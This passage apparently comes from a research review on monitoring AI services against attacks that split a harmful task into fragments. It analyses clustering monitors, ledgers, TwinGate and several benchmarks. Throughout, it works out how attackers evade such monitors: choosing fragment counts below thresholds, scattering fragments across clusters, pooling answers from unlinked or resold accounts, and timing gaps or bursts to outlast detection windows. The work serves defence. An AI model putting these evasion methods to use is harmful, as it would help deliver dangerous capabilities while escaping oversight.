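A stateful monitor can compensate for the weak evidence in each fragment by comparing fragments. The online monitor of Brown and colleagues (2026) scores each new request for suspicion, embeds it as a vector and routes it to the most similar cluster. It merges clusters that repeatedly match the same texts. Each cluster stores its texts and their scores in a buffer, which drops exact duplicates and ranks the rest from most to least suspicious. A second language model then reviews the request if the request's score is high or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material.

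The condition on the cluster has two parts. Let $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the scores of the earlier entries in the cluster, from highest to lowest. The monitor calls for a review when

$$s_{(1)} + s_{(2)} + \dots + s_{(k)} > \theta \quad\text{and}\quad s_{(k)} > \phi.$$

The $k$ highest scores must add up to more than a threshold $\theta$, and each must be above a floor $\phi$. The floor prevents one very suspicious entry from triggering reviews for everyone whose request is close to it. Brown and colleagues tuned the thresholds on separate data.

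Suppose, using invented numbers, that $k = 3$, $\theta = 1.2$ and $\phi = 0.3$, and that a request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger a review on its own. The rival splits the recipe in three different ways, all his requests land in the same cluster, and nobody else has asked anything suspicious there.

| Split | Score of each fragment | Three highest earlier scores | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
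| 3 fragments | 0.70 | Only two exist when the last fragment arrives | No review |
| 8 fragments | 0.45 | 1.35 | Review from the fourth fragment on |
| 16 fragments | 0.35 | 1.05 | No review |

The rule catches the middle split and misses the other two. With three fragments, the rival finishes before the cluster contains enough earlier entries. With sixteen, each fragment passes the floor, but no three scores add up to 1.2. The rule stops firing once the average of the three highest scores falls to 0.40. Sending more fragments at 0.35 doesn't trigger it, because it counts only three.

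If the monitor added up every score, it would catch the sixteen fragments, which total 5.6. But 500 harmless questions about ovens, scored 0.02 each, total 10, so the monitor would then review every popular topic. The limit of $k$ entries protects ordinary users from this, but it also helps a careful attacker avoid detection.

Real scores vary, which restores some of the advantage of having more fragments to examine. Suppose each of the sixteen fragments has a 20% chance of being slightly clumsy and scoring 0.45 instead of 0.35. Two clumsy fragments and one ordinary one add up to 1.25, which is enough to trigger a review. At least two of the first fifteen fragments will be clumsy in about 83% of campaigns, so the review would usually come before the last fragment. An attacker who splits a task into many fragments therefore has to keep nearly all of them bland, not just keep the average score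 low.

Routing can also defeat the rule. If the eight fragments from the middle row fall into four clusters, two in each, no cluster has three suspicious entries, and the monitor misses a campaign it would have caught in one cluster. Brown and colleagues' red team, people who attacked the monitor to find its weaknesses, managed to scatter attacks over nearby clusters like this, so the final version of the monitor looks at a group of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Finer splitting probably makes scattering more likely, since narrower questions have less in common, but the paper does not measure how often scattering happens at different fragment counts.

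A review also doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the second model still has to recognise a campaign in the entries it receives. In the tests on mixed traffic, the stateful monitor had better campaign recall than the stateless one at similar false positive rates, but its advantage was smaller when there was much more background traffic.

### Activity in other sessions

The red team's attacks provide some evidence on whether this monitor works better with more related material. Over two months, six people made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of the monitor, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker could not.

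Brown and colleagues found that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity in other sessions built up. This was true of both distributed attacks and ordinary jailbreaks, because people looking for a working jailbreak tend to try variants across sessions. The flagging rate also rose with the length of the conversation itself, from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, but it did not rise further in longer conversations.

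Part of this contrast probably comes from the monitor's design. The second model is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as strong and repetition within one session as weaker. The monitor also shortens each transcript before passing it on, so the model may never read the later part of a long conversation. The result shows that this monitor uses material from other sessions, but we can't infer that long conversations contain less evidence. In fact, the monitor caught all 29 of the red team's attempts to split a task within one conversation.

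Related activity was measured in tokens, not fragments, so ten short fragments could count the same as two long ones. The red team also chose when to continue and when to start again, so sessions with a lot of related activity may differ from the others in ways that affect detection.

### Putting the answers back together

If an attacker needs $n$ pieces and gets each one right with probability $r$, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $r^n$. Splitting the task into smaller pieces makes each one easier, which raises $r$, but it also increases $n$. Finer splitting improves the attacker's chance of success if $r$ rises enough to offset the larger $n$.

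Brown and colleagues (2026) varied the number of subagents directly. On ten hard Cybench tasks that it could not solve alone, the weak supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, had these solve rates with disguised jobs for gpt-5.2 subagents:

| Subagents | Solve rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.367 |
| 20 | 0.200 |

The supervisor did best with ten subagents, and no better with twenty than with three. A likely reason is that a weak model has trouble planning twenty jobs and making sense of twenty reports. However, the rates are what three runs of each task would give, with 7, 11 and 6 successes out of 30 for three, ten and twenty subagents, and even the largest difference, five successes, could easily be chance. The paper also gives no detection rates for the three settings, so we can't tell whether an attacker with twenty subagents would at least have been harder to catch.

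How the attacker split the task mattered at least as much as the number of fragments. In the sequential attack, the same two models solved the task in 64% of runs when the supervisor chose each step after seeing the previous answer. With a plan fixed in advance, they solved it in 28% of runs, less often than when the supervisor passed the whole task on (42%). Benchmarks with fixed splits may therefore underestimate what an attacker can achieve with a given number of fragments.

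Separate contexts make the attacker much harder to catch, but they also seem to lower his success rate. The sequential attack solved 23 of 36 runs on twelve tasks, and the distributed attack apparently faced ten of those twelve. Even if the sequential attack solved all six runs on the two missing tasks, it solved 17 of 30 on the rest, or 57%, compared with 37% for the best disguised distributed attack.

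DecompBench has the largest set of split tasks, but its results don't show clearly how success changes with the number of subtasks. Kothamasu and colleagues grouped their results by number of subtasks and found no trend that all seven agents shared. GPT-5-mini completed about 68% of the split tasks, which corresponds to a 94% success rate per subtask for a task with six subtasks. At that rate, it would complete about 82% of tasks with three subtasks and 56% of tasks with nine. The data can't confirm or rule out such a decline, since only one task has three subtasks and only one has nine. The groups in between contain different tasks, and a task with eight subtasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to splitting.

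The failures suggest that assembly becomes difficult late in a campaign. Among 198 failures that did not involve a refusal, GPT-5-mini made its first mistake in the last third of the sequence in 57% and in the first third in 28%. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, first mistakes would be slightly more common early on. The pattern may arise because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. In one case, an agent misread a reply from an earlier step and passed on the wrong value. The remaining steps used it, and the agent reported success.

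A campaign that fails overall can still do damage by partly succeeding. GPT-5-mini passed 87% of the individual checks in the split tasks, and its rate of complete success was 68%. Splitting a task into more fragments might therefore lower the attack success rate while the attacker still gets most of what they wanted.

In BSD, by contrast, more fragments helped the attacker. Brown and colleagues (2025) used Mixtral-8x22B as the attacker's own model and GPT-4.1 as the guarded one, and found that accuracy on the harmful questions increased with the number of subquestions. They checked whether splitting helps simply by letting the models reason for longer, but the benefit came from the guarded model's answers. On milder questions that GPT-4.1 would answer directly, splitting lowered accuracy. When a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered its own subquestions, accuracy stayed between 27.6% and 33.2%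 for 3 to 12 subquestions.

Missing answers matter less in BSD than in the Cybench tasks, because each subquestion makes sense without the others and the attacker only has to pick one of several options at the end. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the subquestions, yet the attacker got 45.3% of the harmful questions right, compared with 1.3% by asking GPT-5 directly. At that rate, an attacker who needed every answer would almost always have failed. More fragments can thus help the attacker when the answers are partly interchangeable, but hurt when each step depends on the one before it.

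The benefit of splitting also depends on what the attacker's model can do alone. The large open model Qwen3-235B scored 73% on BSD both without help and with six subquestions to GPT-5. In the Cybench experiments, the supervisor GLM-5 solved 90% of the tasks both alone and with ten disguised subagents. Attackers with models this strong have little reason to use the guarded service for these tasks, so the number of fragments hardly matters.

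### Recall against the number of fragments

None of the benchmarks discussed here reports a full curve of campaign recall against the number of fragments with everything else fixed. BSD reports a curve for the attacker's accuracy, and Brown and colleagues (2026) report three points for the solve rate, but neither reports recall at the same settings. Azarafrooz tests each detector on two fixed versions of his dataset and does not vary the number of fragments within an attack.

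FragBench does not supply such a curve, although its campaigns range from 4 to 16 fragments and Mehta and colleagues report an F1 score for each one. Those scores mostly reflect how many attack events a campaign has. The researchers test each campaign against the same large pool of harmless events, so a campaign with few attack events faces as many false alarms as one with many. Suppose a detector always finds 90% of attack events and raises 100 false alarms. Its F1 score is 0.62 for a campaign with 100 attack events and 0.15 for one with 10. This is probably why the best detector's F1 score for one sparse campaign is only 0.063, even though its accuracy there is 94.7%, about the same as for the other campaigns.

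The number of fragments might also identify attacks in FragBench. Mehta and colleagues made harmless chains of 7 to 14 fragments, so any chain with 4 to 6 or 15 to 16 must be an attack. A programming error also made too many of the harmless chains exactly 8 fragments long. The paper's detectors score single events and may not detect these differences in length, but a detector that judged whole chains could learn to recognise the shortest and longest attacks by length alone. Its recall would then appear to depend on fragment count for a reason that would not exist in real traffic.

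## What if the service cannot tell which accounts belong together?

The clustering monitor and the ledger of released pieces both check a request against earlier ones. This works only if they compare requests whose answers reach the same person, and an attacker can make that hard by using accounts with nothing visible in common. Sun and colleagues built the 91-task benchmark to study this case. They first calculated the best performance any detector could achieve, then tested real detectors.

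### Linked requests and pooled answers

Sun and colleagues distinguish the linkable group, which the service can see, from the access coalition, a party that can pool all the answers it receives. The harm depends on the coalition, which may be one person with many accounts or several people who share what they learn.

A group of accounts can contain only part of a coalition, or it can contain several coalitions. A rival with four unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over four groups. An office where thirty people share one login is a single group, but it contains thirty coalitions if colleagues never exchange answers. A service that keeps a ledger for each group would miss the rival and might flag the office as an attacker.

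To see why this matters, suppose the bakery also has a secret biscuit recipe with only three parts. One morning it receives three questions, each from a new account:

| Time | Question | Who reads the answer if this is an attack | Who reads the answer if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 | Which flour do you use? | The rival | A customer with an allergy |
| 9:10 | How much butter is in them? | The rival | A customer on a diet |
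| 9:20 | How hot is the oven? | The rival | A customer who burned her own biscuits |

The bakery's records are the same in both cases, so a detector that works from them must make the same decisions in both, or choose randomly with the same probabilities. If it answers all three questions, it gives the rival the recipe in one case and does no harm in the other. If it refuses the question about the oven, it stops the rival in one case and turns away an honest customer in the other.

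A better language model doesn't remove this ambiguity, because identical records lead to identical scores. Sun and colleagues prove that the ambiguity remains for anything the service computes from the requests, including embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and draft answers that it checks before release. To tell the cases apart, the service needs information from outside the requests, such as proof of who owns an account.

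The proof rules out certainty, but a detector's guesses might still often be right. If three new accounts that requested the three parts of one recipe within twenty minutes nearly always belonged to a rival, the service would usually be right to refuse the third request. How much such guesses help depends on how many innocent people send the same requests, and in what pattern.

### The lowest attack success with one attempt

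Sun and colleagues calculate the best possible result for the case in which guessing doesn't help at all. For each piece $i$ of task $h$ (they call the pieces operations), let $c_{hi}$ be the number of matched controls, the harmless requests for that same piece. Let

$$d_h = \min_i c_{hi}, \qquad D = \sum_h d_h.$$

So $d_h$ is the number of controls for the least requested piece of task $h$, and $D$ is the sum of these numbers over all tasks. Let $B$ be the expected number of matched controls that the detector blocks during one campaign. The lowest attack success that a detector can achieve on its worst-protected task is then

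$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\right).$$

The result rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker fixes his requests in advance and tries each piece once.
- He needs every piece and has no other way to get it.
- Each request supplies only one piece, and tasks have no pieces in common.
- Given everything the detector can see, each of the $c_{hi}+1$ requests for a piece is equally likely to be the attacker's.
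- The detector knows exactly which piece each request supplies, and which piece of each task has the fewest controls.

The formula depends mainly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which Sun and colleagues call role exchangeability. The assumption about what the detector knows favours the defender, so a real detector would normally do worse than the formula predicts.

The bakery's honey cake shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 40 honest customers ask about the flour, 12 about the honey, 90 about the oven and 30 about the resting time. The rival asks one question of each kind. Thirteen people therefore ask about the honey, and the bakery cannot tell which one is the rival. To refuse him with probability $r$, it has to refuse $12r$ honest customers on average. If it refused questions about the oven instead, it would have to refuse $90r$. The bakery therefore does best to refuse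 questions about the honey, and $D$ is 12. If it is willing to refuse 3 honest customers per campaign on average, it can refuse all questions about the honey in a quarter of campaigns, chosen at random, and the rival succeeds in the other three quarters.

With several recipes to protect, the bakery should make one random choice for all of them. Suppose it can guard each of two recipes half the time. If it always guards both or neither, the rival gets nothing in half of his campaigns, compared with a quarter if it decides separately for each recipe. The formula therefore also holds when the attacker wins by completing any one task in a fixed set.

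The simplest case in the benchmark has one control for each piece. There are 91 tasks with 365 pieces, so $D$ is 91, and a detector must block 91 of the 365 controls, or 24.9%, to stop every attack. The share is about a quarter because a task has about four pieces and the detector has to refuse one of them to everybody. Adding controls doesn't change the percentage if all pieces get the same number. With ten controls per piece, the detector would have to block 910 of 3,650.

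In the real benchmark, the 11,393 matched controls are spread unevenly, with between 10 and 53 per piece and an average of about 31. The piece with the fewest controls in each task has only about 22 on average, so $D$ is 1,998, and the share of controls wrongly blocked to stop every attack falls to 17.54%. This is still far above the 1% cap that Sun and colleagues set for wrongful blocks of matched controls. At that cap, the formula gives an attack success of about 94%, even for a detector that interprets every request correctly.

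The detector can do somewhat better if it doesn't have to protect against all tasks equally. By concentrating on the tasks with the rarest pieces, it can stop a quarter of them while refusing 2.23% of controls, compared with about 4.4% if it spreads its protection evenly. Shared pieces also help the detector, because one refusal can then disrupt several attacks. When Sun and colleagues merged pieces from different tasks until 80% were shared, the share of controls refused in order to stop every task fell from 17.54% to 13.41%. Assuming that tasks share no pieces may therefore overstate the defender's difficulty, but not by much.

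### Regular customers and strangers

The assumption of equal likelihood fails if honest users come back under accounts that the service recognises. Suppose all legitimate questions about the honey come from one cookery school's account. The bakery can then refuse the first honey question from any new account and answer that account's later ones. The school is refused once, while the rival, who asks only once from a new account, never gets the answer.

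Sun and colleagues calculated what share of controls such a rule would block in two extreme cases, which used the same requests and differed only in the accounts behind them. When all controls for a given piece came from one stable group, the rule stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.80% of controls. This matches one refusal for each of the 91 tasks, since 91 out of 11,393 is 0.80%. When every innocent user appeared under a fresh account, the same protection meant blocking 17.54% of controls.

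Real traffic presumably lies somewhere between the two. Sun and colleagues drew 800 groupings at random and let the detector block 1% of controls in each. The median attack success was 80%, and in the middle 90% of groupings it ranged from 36% to 91%. The defence can therefore be useful or almost useless depending on the grouping. But these percentages describe the groupings the researchers chose to sample, and nobody has published data on how real users who need the same function are spread over accounts.

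The favourable extreme is also fragile because it depends on honest users being regulars and the attacker being a stranger. A service with many new customers would have to refuse many of them on their first visit, and an attacker with an established account wouldn't look like a stranger.

### The detectors on the 91 tasks

The formula assumes perfect knowledge of what each request supplies, so Sun and colleagues also tested detectors that read ordinary text. The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks, drawn from 20 families of related tasks. They used other families to train the detectors and choose thresholds. A further test used 11 families that were new to every detector. They chose each threshold so that the detector wrongly blocked at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of background requests on the calibration tasks, then kept it fixed.

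The table gives, in percent, attack success with one attempt per piece and the share of matched controls blocked. All detectors stayed within the 0.5% cap on background requests.

| Detector | Attack success, main test | Controls blocked, main test | Attack success, unseen families | Controls blocked, unseen families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier of word patterns | 94.61 | 1.32 | 100 | 0 |
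| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100 | 0 | 99.01 | 0.32 |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.64 | 0.64 | 2.54 | 64.73 |
| Judge with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.44 | 1.38 | 48.60 | 19.04 |
| Judge of neutral capability records | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ledger that matches requests to stored examples | 93.88 | 1.42 | 83.47 | 4.56 |
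| Exact ledger for the whole service | 0 | 22.34 | 0 | 25.49 |

No detector reduced attack success substantially while staying within the caps. Poorly chosen thresholds explain part of this. For example, the judge of neutral records blocked nothing on the unseen families at its fixed threshold, but another threshold would have cut attack success to 43.22% while blocking 24.70% of controls. Sun and colleagues therefore also searched for the best thresholds on the unseen families themselves, which a real service couldn't do. Even then, the lowest attack success was 96.29% with 1% of controls blocked and 60.25% with 10% blocked. Attack success reached zero only when a detector blocked 65.40% of controls.

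At most of these thresholds, the detectors hardly distinguished attackers from honest users with the same need. Across 1,381 settings, the median detector blocked attack requests 1.03 times as often as matched controls. This is partly by design, because the benchmark rotates the attacker's role among equivalent requests so that the wording can't identify the attacker. The ratio is good evidence that the detectors found no other reliable clue in the benchmark's traffic, but it doesn't measure how many clues real attackers leave.

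When the service keeps a separate exact ledger for each linkable group of accounts and every request comes from a new account, attack success is 100% and the service blocks no controls. Exact ledgers record every request correctly, so the attacks succeed because the service cannot link the accounts.

A single ledger for the whole service stops every attack, but in that test it also blocked 22.34% of the 2,167 matched controls. It has to treat all users as one possible coalition, so it withholds the last missing piece of a task from everybody. On the same traffic, a planner who knew all future requests could have withheld the least requested piece of each task and blocked only 17.12%. The ledger blocked about 1.3 times as many controls because it has to decide as requests arrive.

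A hypothetical detector with information about who pools the answers would stop every attack without blocking any controls, because it would withhold the last piece only from the attacker. This information would therefore help more here than any improvement in how the detector interprets requests.

Whether 22% is too much depends on the capability. In one of the benchmark's traffic mixes, matched controls are 0.061% of harmless requests, and the single ledger would block about 0.016% of all harmless requests. A service might accept this for a rare and very dangerous capability, even if it turned away a quarter of the legitimate users who needed it. It could hardly do the same for common programming functions. Sun and colleagues' cap of 1% is reasonable for ordinary functions, but a service could choose a different cap for other capabilities.

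### When more honest users want the same thing

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of matched controls. On the unseen families, with one control per initial attack request, the judge with a running summary held one-attempt attack success to 39.77%, and the judge of neutral records held it to 64.99%. Both judges apparently stayed within both caps. With 11.55 controls per attack request, every detector within the caps let at least 99.43% of attacks succeed.

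This is surprising at first because the formula depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $D$. With ten times as many controls per piece, both numbers would be ten times as large for the same percentage of blocks, and the ideal detector would do equally well. The real detectors must therefore have reacted to the extra controls.

At the highest density, the judge with a running summary still held attack success to 37.86%, about the same as before, but it now blocked 16.29% of controls. A likely reason is that the judge looks for related requests that accumulate. Most of these come from the attack when few honest users want a function, but when many do, their requests accumulate too, and each one looks like the next step of a campaign.

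More controls didn't always have this effect. In a separate check on the main families, the ledger with stored examples stopped every one-attempt attack within the caps, even with 26.75 controls per attack request. However, its stored examples included the attacker's original requests and none of the controls, so it may have stopped the attacks just by matching those texts.

Retries make all these results worse for the defender. As the number of attempts grows, the attack success rate approaches 100% at any fixed low rate of wrongful blocks, even against the ideal detector.

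### Why TwinGate succeeded on anonymous traffic

TwinGate seems to contradict these findings. Sun and colleagues designed it for a service that sees only the text of each request, without an account or network address. On their own data, it caught about 77% of harmful goals and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Bowen Sun is the first author on both papers. The TwinGate paper appeared in April 2026, and the one on the 91 tasks, which includes TwinGate among the systems it tests, appeared in August.

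TwinGate works by learning which questions tend to serve the same harmful goal. Its encoder turns each text into a vector $z$, and training adjusts the encoder to make the following quantity small for each harmful text $i$:

$$\log\Big(\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}}\Big) - \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{g\in G_i} s_{ig}, \qquad s_{ik} = \frac{z_i\cdot z_k}{\tau}.$$

Here $s_{ik}$ measures how similar texts $i$ and $k$ are, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. $G_i$ contains the $n_i$ other texts in the training batch that belong to the same harmful goal as text $i$. The second term rewards the encoder for placing texts from one goal close together. The first term grows when any text lies close to text $i$. The second term offsets this only for texts from the same goal, so training pushes other texts away. Harmless texts appear only in the first term, so the encoder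 learns to keep them away from attacks but not to cluster them together. Clustering them could put innocent users with related questions close enough together to trigger a block.

Fragments of one goal may have so little in common that the encoder can't easily connect them, so Sun and colleagues also train it on the original, undivided goal. A question about old wiring and one about insurance may look unrelated, but each has something in common with a plan for insurance fraud by arson. Training that moves both towards the plan also moves them towards each other. The undivided goals never appear in the test traffic. Detection became clearly worse when Sun and colleagues left these goals out of training, or when they also pulled together harmless texts from one goal.

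The test was large and demanding in several ways. The corpus of 3.62 million instructions covers about 8,600 harmful goals and includes about 604,000 standalone harmless requests. The harmful goals come from four public safety benchmarks, and Sun and colleagues kept a set of fragments only if the combined answers earned the highest rating for harm. They put all fragments of a goal in the same part of the data, so the test contained only goals that TwinGate had not seen. TwinGate also did nearly as well on attacks by a splitting model that the researchers had left out of training.

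At the same recall, a monitor that keeps a window of recent requests had nearly a hundred times as many false positives as TwinGate, blocking more than 10% of harmless requests. TwinGate is therefore an improvement over simpler detectors in this kind of traffic. The test doesn't measure how TwinGate treats honest people who need the same answers as the attacker.

Sun and colleagues took the harmless requests from general collections of instructions and conversations, and did not select them to match the attacks. An electrician may ask the same question about old wiring as an arsonist, but most people in these collections want help with an essay or a piece of code. TwinGate can therefore do well on this mixture by recognising the kinds of questions that harmful goals require. That is not enough in the 91-task benchmark, where the matched controls ask for exactly what the attacker asks for.

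TwinGate's low overall false positive rate doesn't rule out this weakness, because matched controls may be too rare in its traffic to affect that rate. Its positive result and the negative result on the 91 tasks can therefore both be correct.

### How fair the adapted versions were

The different controls explain why these detectors couldn't do well on the 91 tasks, but the adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor blocked nothing because both had additional handicaps.

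The adapted TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens of each request, about 4% of a typical one, and many requests shared much of that text. Sun and colleagues repaired it by removing the shared text and raising the limit to 512 tokens. The repaired version distinguished requests for protected functions from ordinary background traffic fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. It did no better than chance at distinguishing the attacker's original requests from the matched controls, with an AUC of 0.496.

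Even after the repair, TwinGate blocked nothing within both caps. Almost every request, from attackers and honest users alike, had an earlier neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.999, so no threshold could usefully separate the two. Some thresholds met the 1% cap on matched controls but blocked 43–63% of ordinary background requests. The encoder was also trained on short questions from general safety benchmarks, while the new requests were long programming jobs. Retraining it on such jobs might help it recognise protected functions, but couldn't reveal who would pool the answers.

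The clustering monitor's own test was easier in the same way as TwinGate's, because it didn't deliberately include honest users who needed the same jobs done as the attackers. Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks into records of ordinary coding agents and web chats, and treated all the exploit exercises in the attacks as forbidden. With ten times as much harmless as harmful traffic, the monitor caught 81–87% of campaigns and refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The monitor benefited from subtle similarities between jobs that served the same exploit.

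The false positive rates also differ, though they aren't directly comparable because Brown and colleagues count conversations and Sun and colleagues count requests. Refusals in 2–3% of conversations are still probably more than the later caps allow, and a detector that needs that many to work would look useless under a much stricter limit.

The adapted clustering monitor also had a much weaker judge, a language model with 2 billion parameters in place of gpt-4.1-mini. The judge received at most four earlier requests and only the first 400 characters of each. After Sun and colleagues removed the text that the controls had in common, the judge gave the same score to 2,529 of 2,533 requests. This result is almost no evidence of how the original monitor would perform with matched controls. The reason to expect the original to struggle is the general argument about pooled answers, which applies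 to any detector that works only from the requests.

### How far the results reach

The 91 tasks are synthetic programming jobs that ran only in a local sandbox. Sun and colleagues could therefore use a program to check whether each answer worked, but it is unclear how well the results carry over to biology questions or to agents that act on real systems. The test on unseen families is small, with 38 pieces in 11 families. The families in the main test resemble those used for training, so that test may favour detectors that learned from examples.

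The matched controls are also constructed. Language models wrote them as variations of the attacker's requests, and Sun and colleagues kept those whose answers passed the same tests. This shows that an innocent person could ask for the same function, but it doesn't show how many people do. That number matters to a defender because, if a harmful task needs a piece that hardly anyone else wants, refusing that piece turns away few honest users, and the attacker has few of them to hide among.

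All the detectors used only requests and account information. Some real monitors also see which tools an agent uses and what happens afterwards. If two accounts attack the same server or work with the same stolen file, that can be evidence of pooling even when the text of their requests shows no connection.

### Linking accounts and making new ones costly

Sun and colleagues suggest two kinds of remedy. A service can obtain independent evidence of which accounts belong together, such as payment details, reputation or verified credentials. It can also limit what people can do with the answers, for example by running a sensitive function in its own sandbox instead of handing over the code. Both kinds of remedy reduce honest users' privacy or convenience.

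The BSD benchmark's defence relies on each user having one known account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), the BSD paper, acknowledges that a determined attacker could switch accounts, but notes that he would need new payment methods and would have to pass new identity checks. It also recommends making disposable identities harder to obtain.

Making accounts more expensive helps some defences more than others. If a service keeps a separate record for each account, an attacker who needs four pieces can evade it with two unconnected accounts, as long as neither receives all four. Even a tenfold price increase may not deter an attacker who needs only two accounts. It does more to limit large numbers of campaigns and retries. It should also make new accounts rarer among honest users, so a rule against unfamiliar accounts would turn fewer of them away.

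Some organisations appear able to obtain accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes companies that collected Claude's answers to train their own models. They bought access from resellers who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's own interface and on other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once, and new accounts replaced banned ones, according to Anthropic as quoted by The Hacker News (2026). These companies wanted to copy the model, but the same supply of accounts could also be used to hide a harmful task by splitting it up. Resellers may also send questions from many unrelated customers through one account, so even requests from a single account may not belong together.

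Anthropic has since revised its privacy policy so that it can ask users of the Free, Pro and Max plans for identification from 8 July 2026, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. It accepts documents such as passports, driving licences and national identity cards, but not scans or digital copies, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The policy doesn't specify when Anthropic will ask, and it exempts business subscriptions. The checks may therefore miss much of the traffic that resellers send through programming interfaces and cloud platforms.

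*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with other organisations, recommends at most one basic credential per person, a visible link between every agent and the person responsible for it, and statistical searches for clusters of fake accounts. According to the framework, however, checks based on state documents, telephone numbers or credit cards are hard to scale.

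Even limiting each person to one verified account wouldn't reveal every access coalition. Two people with genuine passports can each ask for half of the pieces and exchange the answers. Verification would still make this attack harder, because the attacker would need accomplices rather than just more accounts, and each accomplice would risk being identified.

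## What do longer time gaps between fragments do to detection?

An attacker may still escape detection by waiting between requests, even if the service can link their accounts. If the bakery's rival asks about the flour in March and the honey in April, a detector can connect the two questions only if it still has a record of the first.

### Clock time and intervening requests

When traffic is steady, a longer time gap between fragments means more requests between them. When traffic varies, gaps of the same length can contain very different numbers of requests. Suppose the bakery gets 20 questions a day in February and 400 a day in December before Christmas. A detector that keeps the last 1,000 questions would cover 50 days in February and two and a half days in December.

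The two kinds of gap affect different detectors:

| Detector | Longer clock gap, same requests in between | More requests in between, same clock gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window that deletes records after a fixed time | Loses earlier fragments | Keeps them, among more harmless material |
| List of the most recent requests | No effect | Loses earlier fragments |
| Buffer of the most suspicious requests | No effect | Loses a fragment if enough more suspicious requests arrive |
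| Language model that reads the full log | No effect | Keeps everything until the prompt is full, but has more harmless text to read |
| Clustering monitor without an expiry rule | No effect | Harmless requests that join a cluster move its centre |
| Ledger of released pieces without an expiry rule | No effect | No effect |

An attacker can put more requests between fragments without waiting longer, either by sending cover tasks or by choosing a busy period. But if the detection window deletes requests by age, he has to wait for the earlier fragments to be deleted.

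### How long the window has to be

In a hypothetical campaign, an attacker sends 12 fragments, one every five days, from accounts that the service can link. The detector raises an alarm when it counts four suspicious requests within its time window. The example assumes the best case for detection, in which the detector counts every fragment as suspicious.

A 7-day window never holds more than two of these fragments. The first two arrive on days 0 and 5, and by day 10, when the third arrives, the first is gone. The fourth arrives on day 15, so the window has to cover 15 days. In general, a window of length $W$ holds at most

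$$\left\lfloor \frac{W}{g} \right\rfloor + 1$$

fragments that arrive at a regular gap $g$, and a detector that needs $k$ of them requires $W \ge (k-1)\,g$.

The attacker in this example waits longer than he needs to. Gaps of slightly more than 7/3 days are enough to evade the 7-day window, and they let him send all 12 fragments in about 26 days instead of 55. He can finish in a little over three weeks if he sends the fragments in bursts of three, just over a week apart, because no window then holds four. A benchmark that tests only regular gaps would therefore overestimate how long a window delays an attacker who knows its length.

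Some detectors gradually reduce the weight of old evidence instead of deleting it. Suppose each suspicious request adds 1 to a running total that decays with a fixed half-life, and the alarm goes off at 4. If the fragments arrive 5 days apart, a total with a half-life of 7 days never rises above 2.6. With a half-life of 13 days, it reaches 4, but only at the eleventh of the 12 fragments. Gradual decay avoids a sharp cut-off that an attacker can exploit, but the detector may respond too late to prevent much of the attack.

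### What a longer memory costs

A 15-day window holds about twice as much harmless material as a 7-day one, and the service has to store and protect it. The number of coincidences grows much faster than the amount of material. Suppose an ordinary customer sends something suspicious-looking at random, on average once every 20 days. The table shows what share of such customers reach the alarm threshold within a single window, and at which fragment the same rule catches the attacker with five-day gaps.

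| Flags needed | Window | Innocent customers who reach it | Attacker caught at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7 days | 0.05% | Never |
| 4 | 15 days | 0.7% | 4th fragment |
| 4 | 60 days | 35% | 4th fragment |
| 8 | 35 days | 0.05% | 8th fragment |

Lengthening the window from 7 to 15 days multiplies the false alarms by about 15, because a false alarm requires four coincidences within the window and each has become about twice as likely. The detector in the last row avoids this by raising its threshold along with its window. It keeps the original false alarm rate and still catches the slow attacker, but only after he has received four more answers. This works only if he produces suspicious requests more often than ordinary customers do. If he slows to one fragment every 20 days, a detector that counts suspicious requests can't distinguish him from them, but his campaign then takes 220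 days.

When their red team attacked the clustering monitor, Brown and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false positives, because harmless requests added to the cluster appeared alongside material that already looked bad. The final version therefore ranks each cluster's entries and passes only the top few to the second language model, which limits how much old material can affect the decision on a new request. The published algorithm has no step for removing entries by age, so an old entry that scores high enough can still contribute to a refusal.

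### The five orderings in CSTM-Bench

The effect of gaps on real AI detectors is much less clear than the arithmetic. Brown and colleagues vary the number of requests between fragments, but not the time between them. They also report results for small and large amounts of traffic at different false positive rates, so the difference in recall doesn't isolate the effect of even the number of requests.

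CSTM-Bench comes closest to testing the timing of a campaign. The per-attack results that Azarafrooz gives for the split with the original wording make it possible to count the misses of the full-log reader for each of the five orderings:

| Ordering | Arrangement | Attack types | Missed by the full-log reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising suspicion | Innocent-looking sessions first, more openly harmful ones later | 8 | 0 |
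| In sequence | Stages of the attack in order, with harmless sessions in between | 9 | 0 |
| Bursts | Clusters of fragments with long quiet periods | 2 | 0 |
| Flood, then needle | Many harmless sessions to fill the detector's memory, then the attack | 3 | 1 |
| Uniform | Fragments spread out evenly | 4 | 2 |

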